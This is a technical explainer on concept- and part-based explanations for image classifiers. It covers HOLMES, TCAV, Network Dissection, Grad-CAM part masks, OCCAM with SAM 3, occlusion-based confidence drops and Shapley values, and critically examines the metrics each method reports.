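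De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran a more controlled test in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (AAAI 2021). They drew simple trains whose wagons contain circles and other shapes, and defined three train types by logical rules. For example, a train with at least two long wagons and at least two freight wagons belongs to type B. They trained one network per type, each about 99% accurate, and then trained small *mapping networks* to detect concepts such as "freight train" from each network's internal activations. Each mapping network needed only 800 labelled pictures. With so few examples, it usually did better than a new network trained directly on the pictures.

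The researchers wrote the rules, so they knew which concepts each network needed. The mapping networks generally extracted these concepts most accurately. None of the three networks needed the concept of an open-roof wagon for its task, and the mapping networks couldn't extract it from any of them. This supports the idea that networks tend to keep the information their task requires and lose the rest.

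The exceptions show that a detector's accuracy doesn't establish whether the classifier uses a concept. "Long train" isn't in the rules for type C, but the mapping network could detect it from the type C network's features because most type C trains in the training pictures were long. Accuracy could be high whether the type C network used length as a shortcut or length was only correlated with other features. "Has a long wagon" was relevant to type B but harder to detect from the type B network, apparently because other concepts the network had learned made it redundant.

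De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then turned the detected concepts into logical arguments. If the mapping networks detect "long train" and "freight train", a reasoning program can combine them with the ontology. A train that is both is a long freight train, and every long freight train is type B, so the picture shows type B. For the three networks, every argument the program produced was correct for 86%, 94% and 91% of the pictures, where "correct" means that the mapping networks had identified the concepts correctly. A valid argument shows that the label follows from the concepts under the ontology, but not that the classifier followed the same steps. The researchers acknowledge this and compare the arguments to reasons a person makes up afterwards when asked to explain a choice.

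### Single units

Other methods tie concepts to a network's features without training a new classification head for each class. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked at one unit (one filter's output) at a time. They ran each network on all the pictures in Broden and marked the places where a unit's response was among its top 0.5%. They then compared the marked area $M$ with the hand-labelled area $L$ of each concept, using the overlap divided by the combined area, summed over the collection:

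$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this figure was above 0.04, a lenient standard. Human raters accepted 71% of the resulting labels for the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written.

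The paper then tested whether it makes sense to look at single units. It applied a random rotation to that layer's 256 units, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it exactly, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%. In the two-feature example, rotating by 45 degrees would leave one unit that responds to torso plus tail and another to tail minus torso. Neither matches a part, though a newly trained detector would separate torsos from tails just as well as before.

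A network without a "tail" unit may still have information about tails. This favours the HOLMES approach, which allows a concept to be spread over many units, an advantage Dibitonto and colleagues cite. Matching units to concepts has the same weakness as a part detector, in that it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concept. It would label the second unit in the example "tail" even though the weight that follows it is zero.

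### Directions that include the class score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, which does bring in the class. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer. The direction at right angles to its dividing line, $v$, then stands for "more striped". TCAV calculates how the class's logit $h_k$ changes with a tiny step in that direction from a picture's activations $a$:

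$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S$ is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

In the two-feature example, the gradient of the horse logit is $(3, 0)$ and the tail direction is $(0, 1)$, so $S$ is correctly zero. But the result depends on the comparison pictures. If the user contrasts tails with torsos, as a HOLMES detector does, the direction becomes $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $S$ is about −2.1. The tail would then seem to count against "horse", but $S$ is negative only because the direction also means "less torso".

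TCAV can also test concepts that aren't on any parts list. For zebras, Kim and colleagues found that "striped" was the most important of the textures they tried in the GoogLeNet network. For dumbbells, "arms" stood out, even though they used only 30 example pictures per concept, taken from a search engine. Arms often appear in pictures of dumbbells, though they aren't part of one.

To test TCAV where the right answer was approximately known, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The proportion of wrong captions differed for each network. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions gave a rough measure of how much it depended on the image itself. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely tracked that accuracy. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more to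 a network, they were right 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

TCAV counts only the sign of $S$, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as high as one with a large effect. Like a saliency map, it measures only the effect of a small change. The score is for a whole class and doesn't show where the concept is in a particular picture.

### Splitting the class's own weights

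The most direct way to find out what the classification head uses is to start from its weights. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, did this for networks whose last step is linear, so that the logit of class $k$ is $w_k^\top a + b_k$. They first trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, with 20 negative examples for every positive one. Each classifier supplies a concept vector $q_i$. They then wrote the class's weight vector as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder $r$:

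$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

The method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the remainder, and allows only positive coefficients $s_i$. Multiplying both sides by the activations $a$ splits an image's logit into a contribution from each concept, $s_i q_i^\top a$, plus the remainder's contribution and the constant $b_k$.

In the two-feature example, the weight vector for "horse" is $(3, 0)$, which is three times the torso vector plus zero times the tail vector. A perfect tail detector would not change this result.

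For a picture that the network classified as "topiary garden", hedge made the largest named contribution, at 21%, followed by palm (8%), tail (7%), brush (6%), sculpture (5%), sheep (5%) and flower (3%). The remainder accounted for 46%. The tail and sheep contributions probably come from hedges clipped into animal shapes, or from features that such hedges share with animals. The sheep vector is only a direction in the feature space, so the split can give it weight in a picture that contains no sheep.

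Zhou and colleagues can measure how much of the score their named concepts leave unexplained, which here is nearly half. HOLMES can't give a comparable figure for evidence that isn't on its parts list. Zhou and colleagues also use the same large set of concepts for every class, so an explanation can include objects other than the main one.

The split is harder to apply to VGG16, because its classification head has several non-linear layers and no single weight vector describes a class. When Zhou and colleagues compared what different networks use for each class, they replaced those layers in VGG16 and AlexNet with a simpler, linear step and retrained the networks, so their results describe the modified versions. For an unmodified network, they propose splitting the gradient of the logit instead. That gradient changes from image to image, so each image gets its own set of concepts instead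 of one set for the whole class.

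## Locating each part in the image

A part detector gives one score per part for the whole picture. A high score for "tail" suggests that a tail is visible, but HOLMES also needs the tail's location to cover it. HOLMES locates the tail with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed to show where in an image a network's evidence for a class lies.

### From a part score to a heatmap

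The last convolutional layer of VGG16 produces 512 grids of numbers, called channels, each with 14 × 14 cells. A channel's values show where in the picture its pattern appears. The network's later layers combine all the cells and lose the information about position. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between complex patterns and spatial detail.

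Grad-CAM first calculates how much each channel matters to a score. Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used the score for a class, but any score that has a derivative with respect to the channels will do. Dibitonto and colleagues use the part detector's score $y_p$ for a part $p$. The weight of channel $k$ is the average derivative over its cells:

$$\alpha_k^p = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y_p}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

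Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells, 196. A positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern would raise the score for the part. The part heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^p = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^p A^k\right)$$

A negative sum in a cell is evidence against the part, often because the cell shows something else. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class and located it less accurately. The last step enlarges the 14 × 14 map to the picture's size of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels.

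The following made-up example uses two channels and three places in a horse photograph. Channel 1 responds to thin upright shapes and channel 2 to short brown hair. The weights for "leg" are 0.6 on channel 1 and −0.2 on channel 2, and the weights for "torso" are −0.3 and 0.7.

| Place | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | "Leg" heatmap | "Torso" heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's leg | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 0 |
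| Fence post | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Horse's torso | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The part detector shares the original classifier's feature extractor, so both heatmaps use the same channels and differ only in their weights. The "torso" heatmap is correct, but the "leg" heatmap is almost as bright on the fence post as on the leg. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole picture, so a channel that responds to thin upright shapes contributes to the "leg" heatmap at the post as well as at the leg. In a real network, some of the other channels may separate legs from posts, but background that looks like the part can still appear in the heatmap. A cell's position also shows only roughly where the part is, because the cell's values depend on pixels well outside its own square.

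### A mask of fixed size

To turn the heatmap into a part mask, HOLMES keeps every pixel at or above the 83rd percentile of that heatmap's values. The mask is therefore the brightest 17% of the picture, or about 8,530 of its 50,176 pixels, whether the part is a torso or a tail. (These figures are a calculation from the cut-off and VGG16's input size, not measurements from the paper.)

Few parts are the same size as the mask. If a horse's torso fills 40% of the picture, the mask can cover less than half of it. If the tail fills 2%, at least 88% of the mask covers something other than the tail, so the confidence drop for "tail" also includes the effect of hiding those other areas.

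Dibitonto and colleagues chose the cut-off with a grid search from the 75th to the 90th percentile, which gives masks covering 25% to 10% of the picture. They looked for the best trade-off between several measures of how the classifier's score changes as pixels are removed or restored, and didn't consider how well the masks fit the parts that people had marked. They ran the search on PASCAL-Part training pictures and kept the same cut-off for the ImageNet classes.

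A percentile threshold also produces a mask however weak the heatmap is. If the tail is out of view, the brightest 17% of a faint "tail" heatmap still becomes the tail mask. But if more than 83% of the heatmap's values are zero, the 83rd percentile is zero too, and the rule as written would cover the whole picture. HOLMES covered nothing for the jaguar whose head the detector missed, so the software must treat empty heatmaps differently.

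Selvaraju and colleagues had used a different cut-off to draw boxes around whole objects. They kept the pixels above 15% of the heatmap's highest value, so the size of the region depended on the size of the bright patch. That would suit parts of different sizes better, though it too marks a region even when the heatmap is faint. In a separate test, they took the network's top five classes for each picture, including some that weren't there, and let Grad-CAM reject a class if its heatmap's highest value was below a fixed threshold. Grad-CAM succeeded if it rejected an absent class, or if the heatmap's brightest point fell on an object of a class that was present. It succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% for an earlier method. A similar threshold could also help HOLMES with parts the picture doesn't show.

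### How well the heatmaps match the parts

Dibitonto and colleagues compared the part heatmaps with the hand-drawn boxes in PASCAL-Part, using 50 held-out pictures for each of the 13 classes. They scored the heatmaps by per-pixel AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the part's box has a higher heatmap value than a random pixel outside it. A perfect heatmap scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

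HOLMES's part heatmaps averaged 0.74. The ordinary Grad-CAM map for the class, scored as if it were the heatmap for each part, averaged 0.66. This baseline is harder to beat than chance, because a map that locates the horse also roughly locates its tail. HOLMES beats chance (0.50) by 0.24, and a map that doesn't distinguish between parts already achieves 0.16 of that.

The part heatmaps scored highest for birds (0.80) and lowest for bottles (0.67). Their gain over the class map was largest for sheep and bicycles (0.13 each) and smallest for dogs (0.03). For aeroplanes, the class map scored higher (0.76) than the part heatmaps (0.74), although the paper says that HOLMES locates parts "consistently" better. The parts listed for aeroplanes include the body and wings, which make up most of the aeroplane, so a map of the whole object may already fit them well.

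An AUC of 0.74 is limited evidence about the masks, because it is measured on the heatmap before the cut and doesn't reflect the fact that every mask has the same area. With such a heatmap, a tail that takes up 2% of the picture could reasonably have half its pixels inside the mask, and the mask would still be 94% something else. The boxes are also imprecise, since a tail that hangs diagonally fills only part of its box and any grass in the corners counts as tail. The published scores are averages over all the parts of a class, so they don't show whether small parts do worse than large ones.

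Some failures are easy to see in the examples. The sorrel's masks for legs and hooves are nearly identical, as one would expect from this procedure. A hoof may be only one or two cells wide, but its mask has to reach 17% of the picture, so it spreads to the nearest similar region, which is the legs. The jaguar's masks for the feet and legs included vegetation, much as other leg masks included grass or soil, and the leg mask also covered some of the head and tail. HOLMES left both parts out of the final explanation because their detectors had F1-scores below 0.7. This filter removed the bad masks here, but it would miss a bad mask from a detector with a good F1-score.

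Dibitonto and colleagues suggest trying other layers, since some parts may be easier to find in earlier ones. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) does this with a similar design. It adds a branch that takes the channels of every layer of the classifier as input, and trains the branch to imitate CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. The branch can score a picture for any concept the user types in. *CE-FAM* applies Grad-CAM to that score in each layer and selects the layer that matters most to the score.

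Kuroki and Yamasaki scored the regions with three measures, which Russo and colleagues later used for OCCAM:

- **EPG** is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the hand-labelled region.
- **NRA** compares the labelled region with the heatmap's top 1% of pixels, top 2% and so on. It plots the overlap divided by the combined area and takes the area under that curve, $U$. It then rescales the result so that a random map scores 0 and an ideal one scores 1:

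$$\mathrm{NRA} = \frac{U - U_{\text{random}}}{U_{\text{ideal}} - U_{\text{random}}}$$

- **Hit rate** is the share of cases with an NRA above 0.5.

On Broden, with the ResNet50 network, CE-FAM had a hit rate of 44% for objects but only 19% for parts. The average NRA was 0.46 for objects and 0.32 for parts. These scores use the best of the four highest-ranked candidate maps for each concept, so a user who sees only the top one should expect worse results. CE-FAM found parts more often than the two earlier methods in the comparison, whose hit rates for parts were 11% and 5%.

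### Copying labels from a similar picture

In GEPC, Rathore and Tadepalli divide a new picture into small regions of similar pixels and copy a part label to each region from an annotated picture, so they don't need a heatmap for each part. They match the two pictures with Hyperpixel Flow, which works well only when the pictures look alike. GEPC therefore first selects the annotated picture most like the new one, preferably with the animal in the same pose and seen from the same angle.

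Hyperpixel Flow represents each point by its features from several layers of the network, enlarged to a common size and stacked. For two points with features $f$ and $f'$, the similarity in appearance is

$$p_a = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{f \cdot f'}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert f'\rVert}\right)^d$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features, and raising it to the power $d$ gives close matches relatively more weight. With $d = 3$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and a cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.22.

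Matching by appearance alone could pair a fence post with a leg, as in the Grad-CAM example. Hyperpixel Flow therefore also compares the shift in position that each match implies between the two pictures. If most good matches imply a shift of about 20 pixels to the left, it gives little weight to a match that implies 90 pixels to the right. GEPC looks up the best match for the centre of each region and gives the whole region the matched point's label.

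Rathore and Tadepalli tested this on the 158 classes of PartImageNet. With features from ResNet101, a convolutional network with more layers than VGG16, GEPC labeled 84.28% of the regions correctly on average. Results for individual classes included 95% for sports cars, 92% for kites (the bird), 87% for yawls and 84% for Walker hounds.

These percentages can't be compared directly with HOLMES's AUC. They are calculated by counting regions, so a torso made of twenty regions affects the score more than a beak made of one, and large areas of sky could raise the score if the count includes background. GEPC's masks can be any size, because a tail's mask is made up of the regions labelled "tail" and no cut-off forces it to cover 17% of the picture. However, GEPC needs a suitable annotated picture. A horse lying down may get poor labels if every annotated horse is standing.

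### Segmenting from a text description

OCCAM gets its masks from SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) built it to take a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outline every matching object in an image. SAM 3 is separate from the classifier, so OCCAM can use it without access to the classifier's channels or gradients.

SAM 3 calculates separately whether the concept is in the picture at all and where it is. Each candidate region's final score is the product of two numbers:

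$$P(\text{match}) = P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{match} \mid \text{present})$$

If the prompt is "tail" and no tail is visible, a fence rail might still score 0.9 as a match. Multiplying that by a presence score of 0.1 lowers its final score to 0.09. The part detectors in HOLMES have no presence score. Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 on difficult phrases for things that weren't in the picture. In a smaller training run, adding thirty such phrases per picture raised the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the correct ones from 0.44 to 0.68.

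Text prompts can also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the example of whether a "mirror" includes its frame, and people could similarly disagree about where a horse's head ends. SAM 3 also outlines every instance, so the prompt "leg" for a picture of a horse and rider could return the legs of both.

Russo and colleagues tested OCCAM's localization on 12,419 pictures from ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to pictures from 919 ImageNet classes. They compared it with CE-FAM and with two methods that match single channels to concepts, CLIP-Dissect and WWW. ResNet50 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches.

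| Classifier | Measure | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM | OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | EPG | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 | **0.65** |
| | NRA | 0.59 | 0.60 | **0.61** | 0.56 |
| | Hit rate | 0.66 | 0.67 | **0.74** | 0.68 |
| ResNet18 | EPG | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | **0.65** |
| | NRA | **0.56** | 0.53 | 0.49 | **0.56** |
| | Hit rate | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.53 | **0.68** |
| ViT-B/16 | EPG | 0.24 | 0.44 | **0.67** | 0.64 |
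| | NRA | 0.17 | 0.45 | **0.67** | 0.55 |
| | Hit rate | 0.05 | 0.04 | **0.78** | 0.66 |

OCCAM ranked best on ResNet18, where it led on two measures and tied on the third. It had the highest EPG but the lowest NRA on ResNet50, and CE-FAM beat it on all three measures on ViT-B/16. OCCAM's scores hardly change between classifiers, as expected when a separate model produces the masks.

The measures in the table need a graded map, but SAM 3's masks are yes-or-no, so Russo and colleagues combined each mask with the classifier's Grad-CAM map for the class. They stress that they did this only for the evaluation. The scores therefore reflect both SAM 3 and Grad-CAM, and producing them required access to the classifier's internals, which OCCAM is meant to work without.

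These results are also for whole objects rather than parts. ImageNet-S has one outline per picture, and Russo and colleagues compared it with the proposed concept whose name was closest to the label. They excluded Broden, which does have labelled parts, from this test because several concepts could match several labels.

Parts are harder to segment than objects, partly because they often have no visible border. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) reports that the original SAM did well where a part had clear edges but struggled with a camel, whose parts blend into one another. SAM also didn't name the regions it found. VLPart, a model trained on labelled parts, could name parts but failed on those of objects it hadn't seen in training.

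SAM 3 still locates parts much less accurately than whole objects. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) tested it with text prompts for both, and measured the overlap between its masks and hand-labelled regions as a percentage of their combined area. SAM 3 averaged 85.3 for whole objects in PASCAL pictures but 33.1 for their parts. On PartImageNet, it averaged 53.9 for parts. OCCAM's masks are therefore probably much more reliable for a fence or a rider than for a horse's tail.

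Mehrab and colleagues improved on this by training a multimodal language model to find the whole object first and then look for the part inside it. The model draws a box around the part, and SAM 2, an earlier version of the segmenter, turns the box into a mask. They used only 1,200 pictures for the part-level training, none from PASCAL-Part or PartImageNet. The average for parts rose to 38.6 on PASCAL-Part and 56.9 on PartImageNet.

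## Occluding a part and measuring the loss of confidence

Once every part has a mask, the next step is to cover the parts and run the original classifier again. This kind of test is older than part-based explanation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's top label and its confidence in the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the confidence in "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

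They also recorded which channel in the last convolutional layer responded most strongly to each picture. For a picture of a car, this channel responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel hurt the classification more than covering the text.

In a smaller experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same facial part in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the network's features changed in the same direction each time. At the fifth layer, covering eyes or noses changed the features more consistently than covering random patches did (inconsistency scores of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.11). At the seventh layer, the difference almost disappeared.

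### The rule HOLMES uses

HOLMES replaces the sliding square with part masks and measures how much masking each part lowers the classifier's confidence, as a percentage of the original confidence. A part appears in the explanation only if this drop exceeds 10% and the part's detector has a calibrated F1-score above 0.7. For example, if a classifier gives a photograph a confidence of 0.80 for "horse", masking a part must lower that confidence below 0.72 to meet the first condition.

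| Covered part | Confidence afterwards | Confidence drop | Detector's F1-score | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.16 | 80% | 0.93 | Yes |
| Torso | 0.48 | 40% | 0.85 | Yes |
| Leg | 0.76 | 5% | 0.88 | No, the drop is too small |
| Tail | 0.68 | 15% | 0.65 | No, the F1-score is too low |

HOLMES leaves out the leg because occluding it only slightly lowered the classifier's confidence in this picture. It leaves out the tail because the tail detector is unreliable, so the mask may have covered something else. The detector's F1-score doesn't change from picture to picture, so HOLMES would leave the tail out of every horse explanation, however large the drop in confidence. Dibitonto and colleagues print the drop and the F1-score for rejected parts too in their example figures, so readers can see why each part was left out.

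Each of the four drops measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when a single part is removed from the full picture. The drops add up to 140%, so they can't be shares of that confidence.

### The drops HOLMES measured

Covering one part lowered VGG16's confidence by an average of 49% on PASCAL-Part and 42% on the ImageNet classes. The largest drop in each picture averaged 82% on PASCAL-Part and 73% on ImageNet. Dibitonto and colleagues conclude that most PASCAL-Part classifications can be attributed almost entirely to one part.

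That conclusion is too strong, because a large drop means only that the classifier does badly without the part, not that the part would be enough by itself. With about four parts per class and an average drop of 49%, the drops in a typical picture add up to nearly 200%. If the largest is 82%, the other three still average about 38%.

The averages also lack a comparison with arbitrarily placed patches. Each mask turns about a sixth of the picture grey, and a grey patch of that size could lower the confidence wherever it landed on the horse, so it's unclear how much of the 49% comes from losing the named part. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square provides such a comparison automatically because it covers every position in turn.

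On PASCAL-Part, the largest drop in confidence averaged 78.5% for animals and 62.1% for vehicles and other objects. Dibitonto and colleagues take this to mean that a single part nearly explains an animal, while an object needs two or more. However, these figures don't fit the overall average of 82%, which should lie between them. The ImageNet classes didn't show the same pattern, with averages of 70% for animals, 73% for tools and 74% for vehicles.

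Individual ImageNet classes ranged from 23% for the zebra to 95% for the Persian cat. The zebra's low figure makes sense if the classifier relies mainly on stripes.

Alongside its ImageNet results, the paper reports that explanations contained 2.28 parts on average, with a standard deviation of 2.46. With a spread that large, some explanations must have had at least five parts, and many probably had one or none.

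### Averages, maxima and log-odds

Russo and colleagues store the plain difference in the class's score before and after OCCAM removes a concept. To evaluate the method, they also calculate a percentage. If $s$ is the original confidence and $s_i$ is the confidence without concept $i$, then

$$\mathrm{CDP}_i = 100 \times \frac{\max(0,\, s - s_i)}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average drop (ADP) is the mean of these percentages over all the concepts removed from a picture, and the maximum drop (MDP) is the largest of them. For the horse in the table, they are 35% and 80%.

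A third measure uses log-odds, $\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of confidence:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \max_i |\ell(s_i) - \ell(s)|$$

For the horse, this is 3.04, from covering the head. Log-odds are useful when the classifier is nearly certain. A fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.99 is a drop of 0.9%, well below HOLMES's 10% threshold. But it lowers the log-odds by 2.3, as much as a fall from 0.50 to 0.09, which is a drop of 82%.

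The $\max(0, \cdot)$ in the percentage formula counts any rise in confidence as zero. Suppose the original confidence is 0.50, and removing each of four irrelevant patches of sky in turn changes it to 0.45, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.60. The signed changes average zero, but the clipped drops are 10%, 0%, 20% and 0%, which average 7.5%. Clipping can raise the average but never lower it, so a classifier whose confidence shifts slightly up or down after any edit will have a positive average drop even for concepts it does not rely on. The stored differences keep their sign, so the unclipped average is also easy to calculate.

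MAD has a different problem, because it takes the absolute value. If removing a rider reveals more of the horse (or an inpainted version of it) and the log-odds rise by 4, the picture's MAD is 4. The rider would then seem to be strong evidence for "horse" when it was evidence against it.

### Losing confidence to a rival class

Softmax confidence can fall because a rival class's score rises, as in the earlier example of the horse and the cow. The size of the drop doesn't show whether this happened.

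Suppose the logits for the picture of the dog and ball are 8 for "Pomeranian" and 6 for "tennis ball", with all other classes negligible. The confidence in "Pomeranian" is then 0.88. Covering the face might lower the Pomeranian logit to 5, or it might leave that logit at 8 and raise the tennis ball logit to 9, if the features of a dog's face had counted against "tennis ball". In both cases, the confidence falls to 0.27, a drop of 69%, and the log-odds fall from 2 to −1.

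The Pomeranian logit alone would separate the two cases, since it falls by 3 in the first and stays the same in the second. But a method that reported only that logit would show no effect in the second case, even though covering the face changed the label. It's best to report both the logit and the confidence when the classifier provides them. OCCAM may have to work with confidence alone.

### Parts that can replace each other, and parts that work together

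Removing one part at a time can mislead even when the masks are perfect and no rival classes are involved. The first of these two made-up classifiers is a numerical example of the earlier case, in which either the head or the torso is enough, and the second needs both.

| Visible | Confidence if either part is enough | Confidence if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Head and torso | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Head only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
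| Torso only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Covering both parts lowers either classifier's confidence by 0.8. The classifier that needs only one part loses no confidence when either part is covered alone, so HOLMES would list no parts for it. Covering either part alone lowers the other classifier's confidence by 0.8, because it needs both. Those two losses add up to 1.6, twice the loss from covering both parts together.

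The classifier shows signs of using parts jointly in the horse photograph. Covering the four parts separately lowers its confidence by 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 and 0.12, a total of 1.12, which is more than its starting confidence of 0.80. Overlapping masks can also make the total exceed the starting confidence.

The softmax can also produce both patterns by itself. Suppose the head and the torso each add exactly 4 to the log-odds of "horse", whatever else is visible. If the log-odds are −2 with neither part visible, the confidence is 0.12 with neither, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. Covering one part removes about 12% of the confidence and covering both removes 88%, so the parts look interchangeable. If a strong rival class lowers the starting log-odds to −6, the confidences are 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88. Covering one part then removes 86% of the confidence, so both parts seem necessary. In both cases,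 covering each part lowers the log-odds by 4.

Russo and colleagues tested the effect of removing several concepts at once. For each of several classifiers that match pictures with text, they took the three most important concepts and removed the least important of the three from each picture, then the two least important, then all three. Accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.26, then 0.13, then 0.08 for one large version of CLIP, and from 0.78 to 0.29, then 0.17, then 0.14 for SigLIP, a similar model. Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP may rely on evidence that is more spread out.

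However, this test starts from concepts that have large effects when removed alone. Two interchangeable parts would each have no effect alone, so neither would reach the top three. Finding them requires covering every pair of parts from the start, which is 21 pairs for seven parts.

A simple formula measures how two parts combine. Let $v(S)$ be the confidence when only the parts in the set $S$ are visible. The interaction between parts $A$ and $B$ is

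$$I = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is −0.8 for the classifier that needs either part and +0.8 for the one that needs both. With more than two parts, it also depends on what else is visible. If the head, torso or leg is enough by itself, the interaction between head and torso is −0.8 when the leg is covered but zero when the leg is visible. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the Archipelago value, which averages the interaction with everything else covered and the interaction with everything else visible. In this example it would be −0.4. The paper finds the average surprisingly robust at detecting interactions that one of the two versions would miss.

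### Sharing the loss with Shapley values

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of a model's input. They differ in how they remove a part, which of the model's outputs they measure, and how they summarise the results. One way to summarise is to remove one part at a time, as HOLMES does. The most popular in the survey is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

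To apply it to a picture, start with every part covered and uncover the parts one by one in a random order. A part's Shapley value is its average gain in confidence at the moment it appears, taken over all possible orders. For $n$ parts forming the set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ appear before part $i$.

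If either part is enough, the head adds 0.8 to the confidence when it appears first and nothing when it appears second. If both parts are needed, it adds nothing when it appears first and 0.8 when it appears second. Its value is the average over the two orders, which is 0.4 in both cases, and the torso's value is the same. The values always add up to the total loss, which corrects both the zeros and the double counting.

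However, the Shapley value is 0.4 for both classifiers, so a user can't tell from it whether a classifier would still recognise the horse with its head hidden. With two parts, the Shapley value is the average of the confidence lost by covering a part and the confidence gained by showing it alone. The first classifier has a loss of 0 and a gain of 0.8, while the second has a loss of 0.8 and a gain of 0, so reporting the loss and gain separately preserves the difference.

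*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) was an early paper to explain individual predictions in this way. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) used results from game theory to argue that Shapley values are the unique solution for a broad class of methods that give each input a score and add the scores up. That uniqueness depends on which properties the scores are required to have, so it doesn't make Shapley values the right answer to every question about a picture.

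Exact Shapley values also require the confidence for every combination of visible parts, which takes 16 pictures for four parts, 128 for seven and 4,096 for twelve. HOLMES needs only one picture per part plus the original. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this exponential growth by sampling. Many combinations leave most of the object covered, so the choice of fill matters even more than when only one part is removed.

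### Keeping just enough of the picture

The converse test covers almost everything and checks whether the remaining regions are enough. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, defined a *minimal sufficient explanation* as a set of regions $R$ that meets two conditions:

$$f_c(R) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x), \qquad f_c(R') < 0.9\, f_c(x) \text{ for every } R' \subsetneq R$$

A set of regions is minimal if it keeps at least 90% of the original confidence and no smaller set inside it does. A minimal set doesn't always have the fewest regions possible. For example, a set of eight regions can be minimal even if a different set of three is also enough, as long as removing any regions from the eight takes the confidence below the threshold.

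Shitole and colleagues divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid and looked for these sets with a beam search, which develops several candidates at once. The search starts with the patches that an existing heatmap ranks highest. In each round, it adds patches to each candidate, runs the classifier on every result and keeps the highest-scoring ones, until they reach the 90% mark. Rathore and Tadepalli use the same kind of search in GEPC, with regions of similar pixels instead of square patches.

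In the first made-up classifier, the head and the torso are each sufficient alone and neither is necessary, so there are two minimal sufficient sets with one part each. In the second, both parts are necessary and neither is sufficient alone, so the only minimal sufficient set contains both. The two classifiers have different minimal sufficient sets even though their Shapley values are the same.

HOLMES's 10% and GEPC's 90% draw the same line. If covering a part costs more than 10%, what remains isn't sufficient by GEPC's standard. In the horse example, the line is at 0.72. Covering the head, the torso or the tail takes the confidence below it, while covering the leg doesn't. If uncovering more of a picture never lowers the confidence, every sufficient set must therefore include at least some of the head, the torso and the tail, but may omit the leg. (This also assumes the same fill, while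 HOLMES uses grey and GEPC uses blur.)

By the same reasoning, redundancy can make HOLMES miss parts. If a picture has two sufficient sets that share no regions, covering a part that touches only one of them leaves the other intact. Confidence then drops by at most 10%, so HOLMES leaves the part out.

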